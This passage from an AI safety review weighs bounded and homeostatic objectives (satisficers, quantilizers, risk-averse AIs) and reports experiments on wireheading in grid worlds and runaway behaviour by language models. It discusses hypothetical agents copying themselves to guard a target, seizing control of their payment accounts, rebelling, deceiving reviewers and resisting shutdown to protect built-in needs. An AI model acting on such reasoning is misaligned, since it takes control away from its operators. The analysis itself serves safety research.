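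The figure of 900 would rise to 9,000 with a discount factor of 0.999, and would have no limit without discounting. If the agent had ten variables with the same disturbances, a single measure that protected all of them would be worth 9,000 even at the original discount factor. Having several needs may therefore be less of a safeguard than it seems. Needs limit one another when they compete for the agent's time or resources, but more control over its surroundings may help the agent meet all of them.

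Allowing a range instead of a single set point helps much more. Suppose the agent's loss is zero between 44 and 56 litres, and outside that range it is the square of the distance to the nearer edge. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the expected loss is only about 0.1 a day, and a perfect cover is worth about 10 instead of 900. Pihlakas and Three Laws often write about target ranges, but their formula uses single set points, which in this example makes the cover worth nearly 90 times as much to the agent.

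People behave similarly. We have built houses, boilers, gas pipelines and power stations to keep our bodies at about 37 °C, even though nobody wants to get warmer without limit.

### Fixed targets and satisficers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar objection in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Telling an AI to make exactly a million paperclips may be no safer than telling it to make as many as possible, because it can never be certain it has made a million. It might have miscounted, or its memories might be false. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for a reading group, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have ten, it always values trying to become more certain over stopping.

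If the agent is already 99.9% sure, complete certainty can add at most 0.1% of the value of success. An agent with no other aims has nothing to weigh against even that small gain.

A deadline can help, because checking is useful only if the agent can still correct a mistake. An agent whose goal is to deliver milk within ten minutes has nothing to gain once the ten minutes are over. A goal of delivering milk as soon as possible is less safe, because the agent could spend years after the delivery making sure that it had succeeded. J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that an AI with the sole aim of delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible has no need to hoard resources or improve itself, since that would only delay the milk. This reason applies only until the milk is delivered.

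A homeostatic agent has no such deadline, because it has to keep its variables on target tomorrow as well. One could reply that seizing resources would provoke people to resist, and that their resistance would threaten tomorrow's target more than a miscount today would. This seems right for an agent that people can stop, but it is less reassuring about one they can't.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) raises a different objection, about agents called *satisficers*. A satisficer only needs its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood) to reach a certain level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong argues that turning itself into a maximiser may be an easier way for it to reach its level. A maximiser always chooses the action with the highest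 expected utility, so it does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure.

A comment on Armstrong's post gives an example in which the satisficer has to change to meet her target. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she makes herself a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, so she expects 9. She could instead decide in advance to refuse the 9, but then she would be acting like a maximiser.

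The general argument is weaker than Armstrong's title suggests. It shows that becoming a maximiser is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, but a satisficer that already expects to reach its target level has no reason to prefer that option. Armstrong agrees that such a satisficer would need some way to break ties. Whether it is dangerous could then depend on the tie-breaking rule, which isn't part of the definition of a satisficer.

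The effect also depends on where the designer puts the limit. A 1% chance of 900 paperclips gives an expected 9, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with that gamble. An agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth in any outcome would value the gamble at 0.09 paperclips, and would much rather have 9 for certain.

Another comment suggests penalising excess. An agent that gets 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, would prefer not to become a paperclip maximiser, which would make far too many. A homeostatic objective like this gives an agent no reason to build something that makes unlimited paperclips, but the agent could still have a reason to build something that puts unlimited effort into protecting the right number.

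### The lazy agent and its tireless copy

A reader commenting on Pihlakas and Three Laws' post raised a problem with an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", meaning it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny improvement in its chances. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and trained network, and remove the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to make the 100 paperclips more secure.

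Under a squared penalty, an empty bin is penalized 10,000 because it is 100 paperclips short. If the chance of losing all the paperclips is one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 1, so a fortress that takes 50 units of effort isn't worth building. But if making the copy takes 0.5 units and the copy removes the risk, the original agent gains 0.5. The copy can build the fortress because it isn't penalized for its own effort.

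Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is only one of several things a safe agent needs. He also denied that making the copy would have no drawbacks for the agent, because a well-designed agent should have several objectives and people would hold it responsible for whatever the copy did. The copy should consider those objectives too, and should recognize that each additional wall brings less benefit. Someone who asks for 100 paperclips also probably plans to take them away and use them, so the agent needn't guard the bin forever.

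The last point is good, and works much like a deadline. The others mostly describe how a well-designed agent would behave, but the question is whether a bounded objective is enough to make it behave that way. Having several objectives doesn't necessarily help either, because, as the reader already pointed out, an agent can pursue its other objectives while the copy builds the fortress. Responsibility would matter if the agent cared about the consequences and expected people to find out.

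The proposal could offer a better answer, because Pihlakas and Three Laws would include objectives such as having few side effects and preserving people's freedom to choose. If the original agent lost reward for side effects caused by its copy, the penalty could outweigh the benefit of building the fortress. But then the penalty would be restraining the agent, rather than the 100-paperclip target, and the designers would still have to define a side effect.

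*Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection. It compares the agent to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do their work, and concludes that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." Companies also have little reason to make lazy AIs, since customers want agents that work hard.

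*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a companion page on the If Anyone Builds It site, predicts that laziness instilled by training would be superficial and would disappear in an AI capable enough to cure cancer. Its reason is that "push on reality" is a simpler rule for planning than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". The second rule is longer, but the page offers no experiment showing that training favours the first.

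The agent might not want to make the copy at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) challenges the usual assumption that an AI would improve itself if it could, because greater abilities help with almost any goal. One reason an agent might hesitate is that the new version might not keep its goal.

A squared penalty makes this a serious concern. Suppose the copy malfunctions and fills the bin with 1,000 paperclips, which is 900 too many. The penalty is then 810,000. The original agent stood to gain only 0.5, so even a one-in-a-million chance of such a malfunction would make the copy a bad bet. The penalty for excess can therefore discourage an agent from creating successors it doesn't trust. But it is a weaker deterrent if the agent can test the copy thoroughly first, which should be easier for a more capable agent.

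### Limiting effort or stakes

Other proposals try to limit how hard the agent pursues its objective, or how much it can gain by going to extremes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses the term *mild optimization* for designs in which an agent stops when it has achieved its goal pretty well, instead of spending more resources seeking the best possible score.

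Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one such design. It takes a source of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by how well they should achieve the goal, and chooses at random from the top fraction, q. If one plan in 100,000 were a disaster that happened to get the highest score, a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with q set to 1% would choose among the best 1,000 plans, so it would choose the disaster one time in 1,000. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose a harmful plan as a random pick from the original source.

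The quantilizer limits how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Its main weakness is that it needs a safe source of plans. Building a fortress around a paperclip bin would be a very unusual plan, but starting another AI agent is now routine for many programmers, so plans copied from them might include it often. The quantilizer would also probably choose a disaster at least once in about 700 independent choices like the one above. Raising q reduces this risk, but it also reduces the benefit of choosing good plans.

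Aspiration-based agents do not maximise. *Aspiration-based designs* (Jacobs, 2024) introduces SatisfIA, a project that designs agents to meet constraints, or "aspirations". *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. Suppose the target is 50 litres in a tank. If one action would leave 40 litres on average and another would leave 60, the agent could meet the target by tossing a coin to choose between them.

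The cover in the earlier example is worth nothing to such an agent, because the disturbances average zero and the expected level is 50 litres with or without it. Under the squared penalty, the cover was worth up to 900.

But the same indifference applies to much larger variations. A tank that is empty half the time and holds 100 litres the other half also averages 50. A drastic plan to seize the water supply could also produce that average. Like a satisficer, the simplest version therefore accepts too many plans, and the designers need further rules to choose a safe one.

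*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests limiting what an AI can gain from extra resources. It proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The AI might still have a dangerous unbounded goal, such as making paperclips, but a small payment could make cooperation more attractive than rebellion.

The ideal is an AI that assigns the following utility to wealth w, in dollars:

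u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A higher α makes it more risk-averse. The utility of having nothing is 0, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 1. Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has an even chance of success. If failure would leave it with nothing, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5, even if success would bring the whole universe. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it should cooperate when

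0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires x to be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. An AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year would accept roughly 10 cents a day. If it thought people were 90% likely to pay, a total of about $81 would be enough. In the first case, an AI that maximised its expected resources would require almost the entire universe.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the AI is 99% sure that it can take over, no payment will satisfy it unless it is more than 99% sure of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that the method may fail for extremely powerful AIs, but suggests that developers might first be able to make deals with less powerful ones. Those AIs might then reveal that they are misaligned or help make later systems safe.

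Too much risk aversion also causes problems. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At α = 0.01, the expected utility is 0.09 for stealing and 0.50 for cooperating. At α = 0.1, it is 0.63 for stealing and 0.51 for cooperating, so the AI tries to steal the $10.

A risk-averse AI also has a reason to make its income more secure, much as the agent with the water tank had a reason to build a cover. If it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, taking control of the account to raise that chance to 99% would nearly double its expected utility. It would do this only if it were fairly sure of getting away with it, but it may have many more opportunities of this kind than opportunities to take over the world.

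Redwood Research also suggests satisfying AIs' preferences when doing so is cheap, because refusing could needlessly turn them against people. That approach relies on the AI having some cheap wants, while risk aversion is supposed to make even an AI with expensive wants willing to accept a small payment.

### Does maximising utility require seeking ever more resources?

Much of the concern about maximisers comes from a more general argument. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap and take its money indefinitely. A useful agent should avoid being exploited like this, and one way is to act as though it is maximising some utility function. The argument's conclusion is that such an agent will want unlimited resources and power.

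A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a utility function can depend on the agent's actions and history as well as on the state of the world. For example, we could define an agent's utility by reference to a very successful trading program. The agent gets 1 for making the same trade as the program if that trade is legal, and 1 for making no trade if it isn't. The agent maximises its utility perfectly but never has a reason to break the law, however profitable that would be.

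An agent's objective can also cover only a small part of the world. Chess programs consider only legal moves, and they play far better than people without trying to hack their opponents' computers. Ignoring everything else doesn't make them worse at chess. A programming agent is harder to confine because its ordinary work may involve the internet, other people's systems and other AI agents.

Preferences about actions could deal with the lazy agent more directly than a target of 100 paperclips. If starting an unauthorised copy always gave the agent the lowest possible utility, doing so would never be worthwhile, however much safer the copy made the paperclips. But the designers would have to decide what counts as a copy. The agent might avoid copying its own code but write a new program that does the same job, or persuade a person to write one.

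According to the essay, such agents may also be harder to train. A trading firm sees its profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The firm could first train an agent to maximise profit and then train a second agent to imitate the first except where the first breaks the rules. As a rough guess, that might double the cost of training, and it wouldn't help if the first agent was too dangerous to train.

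It is also unclear whether an agent would keep its preferences about actions as it became more capable. The mathematics can't settle this, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards twitching.

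## Do learning systems respect bounded targets? The experiments

The arguments about fortresses and copies concern the best plan under a bounded objective. A trained agent may never find that plan, so it can also fail in ways those arguments don't cover. This section distinguishes three failures. With a *wrong optimum*, the best plan under the objective is itself harmful. With a *missed optimum*, the best plan is fine but the agent doesn't learn it. With a *lost target*, the agent is given the target only in a prompt, not through training, and stops following it partway through.

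### A reward that agents could give themselves

An agent that can gain only a small, fixed amount by tampering with its reward seems to have little reason to do so. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether capping the reward protects against wireheading.

The agents operated in a small grid world. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. The reward for success was nearly 1 if the agent finished quickly and 0.1 if it took all 640 steps.

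Each agent also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slightly at each step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowered the first need by 0.1. Picking something up, or opening or closing a door, lowered the matching need to zero. Drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The agent earned an extra reward whenever drive fell.

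These rewards telescope, so their sum over an episode can't exceed the starting drive. An agent that fails the task can therefore earn at most 0.75.

Metoyer then trained 80 agents with a reset action that set all three needs to zero, and 80 without it, varying how fast the needs grew and one setting of the learning algorithm. An agent that used the reset action on the first step got the whole 0.75 at once. Of the agents without the action, 71 learned to solve DoorKey, compared with 2 of those with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 agents without the reset action succeeded and none of the 20 with it did.

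### Why this was not the best plan

The reward did not encourage agents to abandon the task. An agent that resets its needs at the first step and reaches the goal at step 17, the typical length of the shortest route, receives a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. Discounting reduces this to about 0.83. Adding the 0.75 from the reset brings the total to about 1.58, minus a little because the agent's needs grow back on the way.

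Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task. In every layout, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and also solving the task. On the same layouts, the trained DoorKey agents typically earned between 0.69 and 0.72, less than half of what was available.

So the best plan includes only a moment of wireheading, after which the agent does its task. The agent failed because it didn't find this plan, rather than because the plan itself was flawed.

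Metoyer made this calculation after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole layout. The real agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid, so they had to search. But the restricted view can't explain the failure, because agents without the reset action had the same view and solved the task in about 20 steps in the setting where Metoyer measured their speed.

### What the failed agents were doing

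The failed agents didn't behave like the rats that pressed a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate their own brains. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would use the reset on about 14% of steps. When their needs grew slowly, the failed agents used it on only 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the algorithm's setting. When their needs grew faster, they used it on 27% or 19%.

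Their other choices were nearly random too. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and with seven actions it can't exceed 1.946. The typical entropy in the four groups with the reset action was between 1.84 and 1.94. These agents got the key in most episodes (73–92%) but opened the door in only 14–17%, and usually wandered until time was nearly up.

Metoyer therefore describes them as failing to learn the task, rather than simply learning to tamper. The suggested explanation is that agents acting randomly already received too much reward. If an agent resets its needs about once every seven steps and each need grows by 1/160 per step, a need reaches only about 0.04 before the next reset. Drive then stays below 0.01, so an untrained agent collects most of the available 0.75. To do better, it has to learn a long sequence of actions from a reward it rarely gets, while the resets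 provide small rewards all the time.

Metoyer didn't test this explanation, but the training records fit it. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ultimately failed, only 7 improved noticeably before getting worse. Most of the others seem to have found the goal by luck and learned nothing from it.

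### Charging for the reset

Metoyer also tried making the agent pay for each reset:

| Cost per reset | Agents that solved DoorKey | Steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agents' performance on the task recovered completely, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset action. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would still fail at this penalty.

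Some arithmetic suggests why the change was so sharp. An agent that resets on one step in seven for a whole episode loses a discounted total of about 0.14 if the penalty per reset is 0.01, and about 1.4 if it is 0.1. Resets can't earn more than 0.75, so random behaviour still yields a net gain under the smaller penalty but a net loss under the larger one. If this is right, the penalty worked mainly by removing the net gain from random behaviour. Metoyer tested no penalties in between, so we don't know exactly where the change happens.

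A penalty for tampering with the reward is a limited safeguard, because the designers have to know which action does the tampering, and if they know, they may be able to remove that action. A penalty is more useful when the action also has legitimate uses.

### The needs helped, but not by being needs

Without the reset action, the same three needs helped agents learn much better. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, and all 20 did when they also had slowly growing needs. When the reset action let agents satisfy those needs by themselves, only 1 of 20 learned the task, fewer than with no needs at all.

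The benefit of giving agents needs seems to have come from rewarding them once for getting the key and once for opening the door, both of which lead toward the goal. Ordinary rewards for those two events would do the same. If needs helped because they keep coming back, agents whose needs stayed satisfied once met should have learned more slowly. They first solved the task after about 283,000 steps, against 312,000 for agents with growing needs, and the difference wasn't significant.

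The need to see new views did poorly by itself. Eleven of 20 agents solved DoorKey when the need grew very slowly, and none did when it grew faster. With a standard novelty bonus, which shrinks each time the agent sees the same view, 17 of 20 agents solved it.

### Dropping and picking up the key

Without a reset action, agents could still exploit their needs by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key. No agent did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. All nine agents that failed DoorKey without the reset action were doing this.

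Repeatedly handling the key was a bad plan even by the agent's own reward. Among agents whose needs grew by 1/20 per step, those that kept doing it had an average return of −0.94. They kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped.

The habit depended on a setting that rescales the algorithm's learning signals within each batch of experience. With the setting off, no agent with the bounded reward ended up handling the key repeatedly. Metoyer then kept the setting off and tried an unbounded reward, which gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door change, including repeats. All 20 agents exploited this, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning a bonus of about 77, compared with at most 1 for solving the task.

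This comparison is the best evidence in the paper for bounded rewards. Handling the key forever was a sensible response to the badly designed unbounded bonus, and a more capable agent would presumably do it even faster. With the bounded reward, the same behaviour was a mistake, and turning the setting off during training removed it. But this isn't a general solution, because it didn't prevent the failures with the reset action, and with the setting off no agent learned DoorKey from the task reward alone.

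Metoyer wrote down predictions before training the agents in each round, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. The failures included the predictions that recurring needs would speed up learning, that repeated handling of the key would carry over to KeyCorridor, and that a formula could predict how often the reset action would displace the task. The hypothesis that this displacement would happen at all held in both tasks. The result is more credible because it was predicted in advance, although readers have to take Metoyer's word for when the predictions were written.

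The larger uncertainty is whether other learners would fail in the same way. All the agents used one algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings. One setting gives the agent a small bonus for varying its actions. Since the failed agents behaved almost randomly, reducing that bonus might make a considerable difference, but Metoyer didn't try it.

### Eating enough but not too much

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested bounded objectives more directly, in grid worlds with an open area of 5 × 5 squares. In the simplest one, the agent collects as much food as it can. In the homeostatic version, it also loses points when the amount of food in its body is too low or too high. Another version adds a need for water, so the agent has to divide its time between food and water.

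Another experiment tests sharing. Two agents have a single square of food, and only one can eat at a time. An agent loses points for being hungry but gains points whenever it lets the other eat.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö tried three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. They trained each agent for a million steps on one world and then tested it for 400 steps in new layouts, repeating this 100 times. For comparison, they included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives the average score per step, using the best of the three networks for each algorithm:

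| Agent | Unlimited food | Food in range | Food and water in range | Shared food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 | −90.8 | −181.8 | −87.5 |
| DQN | 19.9 | −90.7 | −182.1 | −81.8 |
| PPO | 9.5 | −92.3 | −184.5 | −88.9 |
| A2C | 0.6 | −92.3 | −184.5 | −89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | −92.8 | −185.5 | 11.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.9 | 8.2 | 16.1 | 41.5 |

DQN is the most informative case. It collected unlimited food as well as the hand-written rules did, so it could clearly navigate. But when it had to keep its food level within a range, it did no better than an agent moving at random. A2C is much less informative because it didn't learn to collect unlimited food.

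The language model, GPT-4o mini, learned only from the text of its earlier steps. It collected food well but struggled to keep the amount in range. It also succeeded at sharing, but Pihlakas and Pyykkö ran only one trial of each test, so that result might be luck.

The hand-written rules scored far better than the learners on the homeostatic tests, so the learners missed a much better plan. We can't tell from the scores how they failed, because an agent that ate constantly and one that starved could both lose about 90 points a step. These results alone are therefore not evidence that the agents became maximisers.

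They also don't show that a bounded target is always too hard to learn. The four-legged animals that Yoshida and colleagues simulated learned bounded targets for two nutrients. Their reward was the fall in drive, whereas the agents in the grid world earned points for eating and lost points for being outside the range, a mixture that may be harder to learn from.

In a test of sustainability, food grew back more slowly as it became scarcer, and never grew back once it was gone. The random agent scored 9.0, while the learners scored between 0.2 and 4.7 and the hand-written rules scored 0.6. The random agent took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map. Its high score did not come from restraint, which is a reason to look at an agent's behavior as well as its average score. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. In preliminary experiments, Pihlakas and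 Pyykkö saw a DQN agent do notably well in 95% of cases and fail badly in the other 5%.

Changing how an agent combines its objectives may make balance easier to learn. In earlier work on "soft maximin", Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas gave extra weight to losses on any objective and made larger gains count for progressively less. An agent then benefits more from fixing its worst shortage than from improving what is already going well. Their best version learned faster than an existing method on three of four small tasks. That is encouraging for training, but the two methods ended up performing equally well, so the new one didn't find a safer plan.

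### Language models that forgot when to stop

In those experiments, the bounded objective was usually part of the training. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead described the objective to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and observed the models' actions over 100 steps. They ran each test ten times.

At each step, the model read the current level of one or two variables and replied with the amount of each resource to consume. Random changes also moved the levels up or down. The supply was unlimited, and the model couldn't consume a negative amount, so it could only wait when a level was too high. After each step the model read its reward, which was lower when a level was too far above or below its target.

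With one variable, both models mostly succeeded, eating when the level was low and waiting when it was high. With two independent variables, they often succeeded for a while and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini had both levels within 4 units of their targets at step 41. It then began taking too much of the second resource, and by the end that level was 227 units above its target of 100.

In a more extreme run, GPT-4o mini took 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, and took 325 units at step 99. The resource's level was then almost 11,000 above its target.

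In a separate test with no target, each resource gave less reward the more of it the model had already collected. The model could take ten units a step, and the best strategy was to divide them fairly evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent about the last 90 steps taking ten units of the first resource and none of the second at each step. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but some runs still failed.

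Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that some runs stayed sound to the end, but a model that went wrong usually didn't recover. They chose not to average the results because runs failed at different times and in different variables, and averages would hide this. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but they could also have counted how many failed. Without that number, we don't know how often the failures happen.

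### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to runaway optimisers. One of their hypotheses is that language models fall back on maximising when uncertain. A simpler explanation is that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent replies.

The runs fit repetition better than maximisation. Since the supply was unlimited, a model trying to maximise its consumption could have asked for a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead increased its request by 5 units at a time, which looks more like continuing a number sequence.

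Claude's lopsided run started with a sensible correction. It had collected 128 units of the first resource and 142 of the second, so it began to favour the first, taking 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2. This brought the totals to 149 and 151. Although they were now nearly equal, Claude continued the pattern, taking 9 and 1 and eventually 10 and 0.

Simply repeating an action can also look like maximisation. In a third run, GPT-4o mini started taking 5 units of the second resource at every step shown in the published record, although it was already about 30 above its target. Random losses averaged less than 5 units per step, so the level kept rising and finished 131 above the target. If a model keeps taking zero units instead, the level will tend to fall and the model will seem to neglect the resource. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also observed neglect, which repetition explains more easily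 than a tendency to maximise does.

Other experiments suggest the same thing. The investment agents that Arike and colleagues tested seem to have copied their own earlier trades, and the models that Kwon and colleagues tested copied earlier programs largely regardless of how those programs had scored.

A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours repetition as the explanation, but leaves open why it would cause trouble only when there are several objectives. Models regulating one variable also had a long record of their own replies, yet they rarely failed. Perhaps models are more likely to rely on the pattern in those replies when they must check two levels at every step, but that is a guess.

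The prompt may also have contributed. It included a target and a penalty-free range around it, but it also stated that rewards depended partly on the action taken and instructed the model to "optimise for the best rewards". It never explicitly stated that the task was to keep both levels steady. A model that had lost track of the target might follow the more general instruction instead.

An experimenter could test the repetition explanation fairly easily by showing a model only the current levels at each step. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the models didn't need the record of earlier steps to do the task. Without that record, the drift should mostly disappear if repetition causes it, but the model should still take too much if it has an underlying tendency to maximise.

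Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Three Laws, the research collective behind BioBlue, lists no rerun on newer models among its posts up to July 2026. Newer models did much better than GPT-4o mini at keeping an assigned goal in the simulated investment fund, so they might also do better on BioBlue. The BioBlue results are a reason to test current models over long runs, but they aren't evidence that those models fail.

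### Which failures bear on the safety case

The safety case for bounded objectives is that an agent with enough of everything has no reason to do anything extreme. The most direct evidence against it would be a bounded objective whose optimal plan is harmful, because a more capable agent would follow that plan more closely. Metoyer found a harmful optimal plan with the unbounded bonus but not with the bounded reward, which gives the case limited support.

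But this evidence is limited, because these worlds are too simple to contain the plans that worry critics. An agent in DoorKey can't build a fortress, lock out its operator or start a copy of itself. A better test, which none of these experiments runs, would give a capable agent a bounded target and a way to make reaching it more certain by harming other people, then compare it with an agent that has an unbounded target.

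A missed optimum is less direct evidence, but developers can't ignore it, because they will deploy the agent that training produces and can't predict its behavior from a proof about the best plan. The failure was harmless in Metoyer's experiments, where the agents wandered around a grid and failed to open a door. It could be dangerous in an agent that controls a patient's insulin, where poor control would itself harm the patient. Better training may reduce this problem, but it would make the agent's behavior worse if the optimum itself were wrong.

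The models in BioBlue lost track of their targets, but this is little evidence about whether training on bounded rewards works, because nobody trained them on those targets. It matters more for the modest proposal of making an existing model behave moderately by telling it how much is enough. Under that proposal, the limit works only while the model follows it. The harness could check the limit instead. A few lines of ordinary code would have refused GPT-4o mini's request for 325 more units when the level was already thousands above its target, whether the model was maximising or just repeating itself.

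## Would built-in needs make an AI safer or more self-protective?

A need built into an agent would be harder for it to ignore than a limit written into a prompt. Some researchers also hope that an agent with needs would care what happens to people. But most of an animal's needs help keep it alive, and an AI that needs to keep running may try to stop people from switching it off.

### Self-preservation as a means and as an end

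In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI would protect itself, whatever its designers wanted it to do. A later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a shorter version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which is quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

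Omohundro calls such tendencies drives because an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. They aren't drives in the biological sense. Hunger fades after a meal, but the chess robot's reason to stay on doesn't fade the longer it runs. The robot also has to work out that losing power would make it win fewer games, whereas an animal can be hungry without any reasoning.

For the chess robot, survival is only a means to winning. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that the argument for self-preservation assumes an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. If a second robot is already bringing the coffee, switching off the first robot doesn't prevent its goal from being achieved.

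A built-in need for energy or for an undamaged body would make survival a goal in itself. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue for designing agents this way, so that an intelligent agent has its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. Shutting down a coffee-fetching robot built this way would defeat one of its goals even if the coffee arrived.

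### What shutdown costs an agent with a need

We can use homeostatic reinforcement learning to work out how strong this reason would be. Suppose the set point for an agent's battery is 10 units, drive is the square of the shortfall, and the discount factor is 0.9. While the agent is on, it uses 1 unit in one step and recharges in the next. Its rewards alternate between −1 and 1 and sum to about −0.5 after discounting. If someone switches it off and removes the battery, its level falls to zero, its drive rises to 100, and it loses 100 units of reward. It should therefore be willing to give up more than 99 units of reward from other parts of its objective to stay on.

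That assumes the designers' formula keeps counting the battery level after shutdown. The table compares this with two alternatives. It shows the total reward for an agent with a full battery and for one that is 5 units short but could recharge fully in one step:

| After shutdown | Full: stay on | Full: shut down | 5 short: stay on | 5 short: shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery counts as empty | −0.5 | −100 | 24.5 | −75 |
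| The agent gets no more rewards | −0.5 | 0 | 24.5 | 0 |
| The battery counts as full | −0.5 | 0 | 24.5 | 25 |

In the first case, the agent always does better by staying on. If rewards end at shutdown, a fully charged agent slightly prefers to be off, because it has nothing left to gain and would avoid some small deviations. An agent low on power still has a reason to resist, so the operator should let it recharge first. If shutdown counts as a full battery, the agent always prefers shutdown and might misbehave to get switched off.

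A need for energy doesn't always make an agent resist shutdown. That depends on what the designers count in the formula that scores the agent's behavior, and a trained agent may not learn the plan that scores best.

Designers could also leave the agent's survival out of the regulated variables. For example, an agent could regulate a room's temperature but not its own battery charge. It would still have Omohundro's reason to stay on, because the room might get cold without it, but the operator could remove that reason by turning on another heater. Doing so would make no difference to an agent that was protecting its own battery.

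### The case for vulnerability

Man and Damasio don't expect their machines to turn on people, as long as the machines also have empathy. They suggest two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019).

Margaret Crable of the University of Southern California writes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths can learn how to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them, and that this hardly prevents them from doing harm. Developers who train a model to recognise distress and reply sympathetically may get a similar result. Damasio says that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which seems to require that things can go well or badly for the AI.

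In Damasio's design, certain internal variables represent the AI's "integrity" or "health". Undesired actions would upset their balance and good actions would restore it. But someone has to decide which actions count as good, and if that reviewer's verdict changes the variables, the agent can protect its health by deceiving the reviewer. Crable similarly argues that threatening to shut down an AI that breaks moral rules might only encourage it to avoid detection. An AI that needed to stay on would have more reason both to obey the rules and to hide when it broke them.

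SelfAwarePatterns had not worried much about AI because it would have no survival instinct, and objects that giving it one could make it dangerous. Omohundro's argument suggests that leaving the instinct out is not complete protection. Still, adding it would give the agent a second reason to resist shutdown, one that would remain after the agent had finished its task.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

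Naoto Yoshida and Man later tested the claim about empathy in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They based their simulation on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent controls all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent goes ten steps with low energy.

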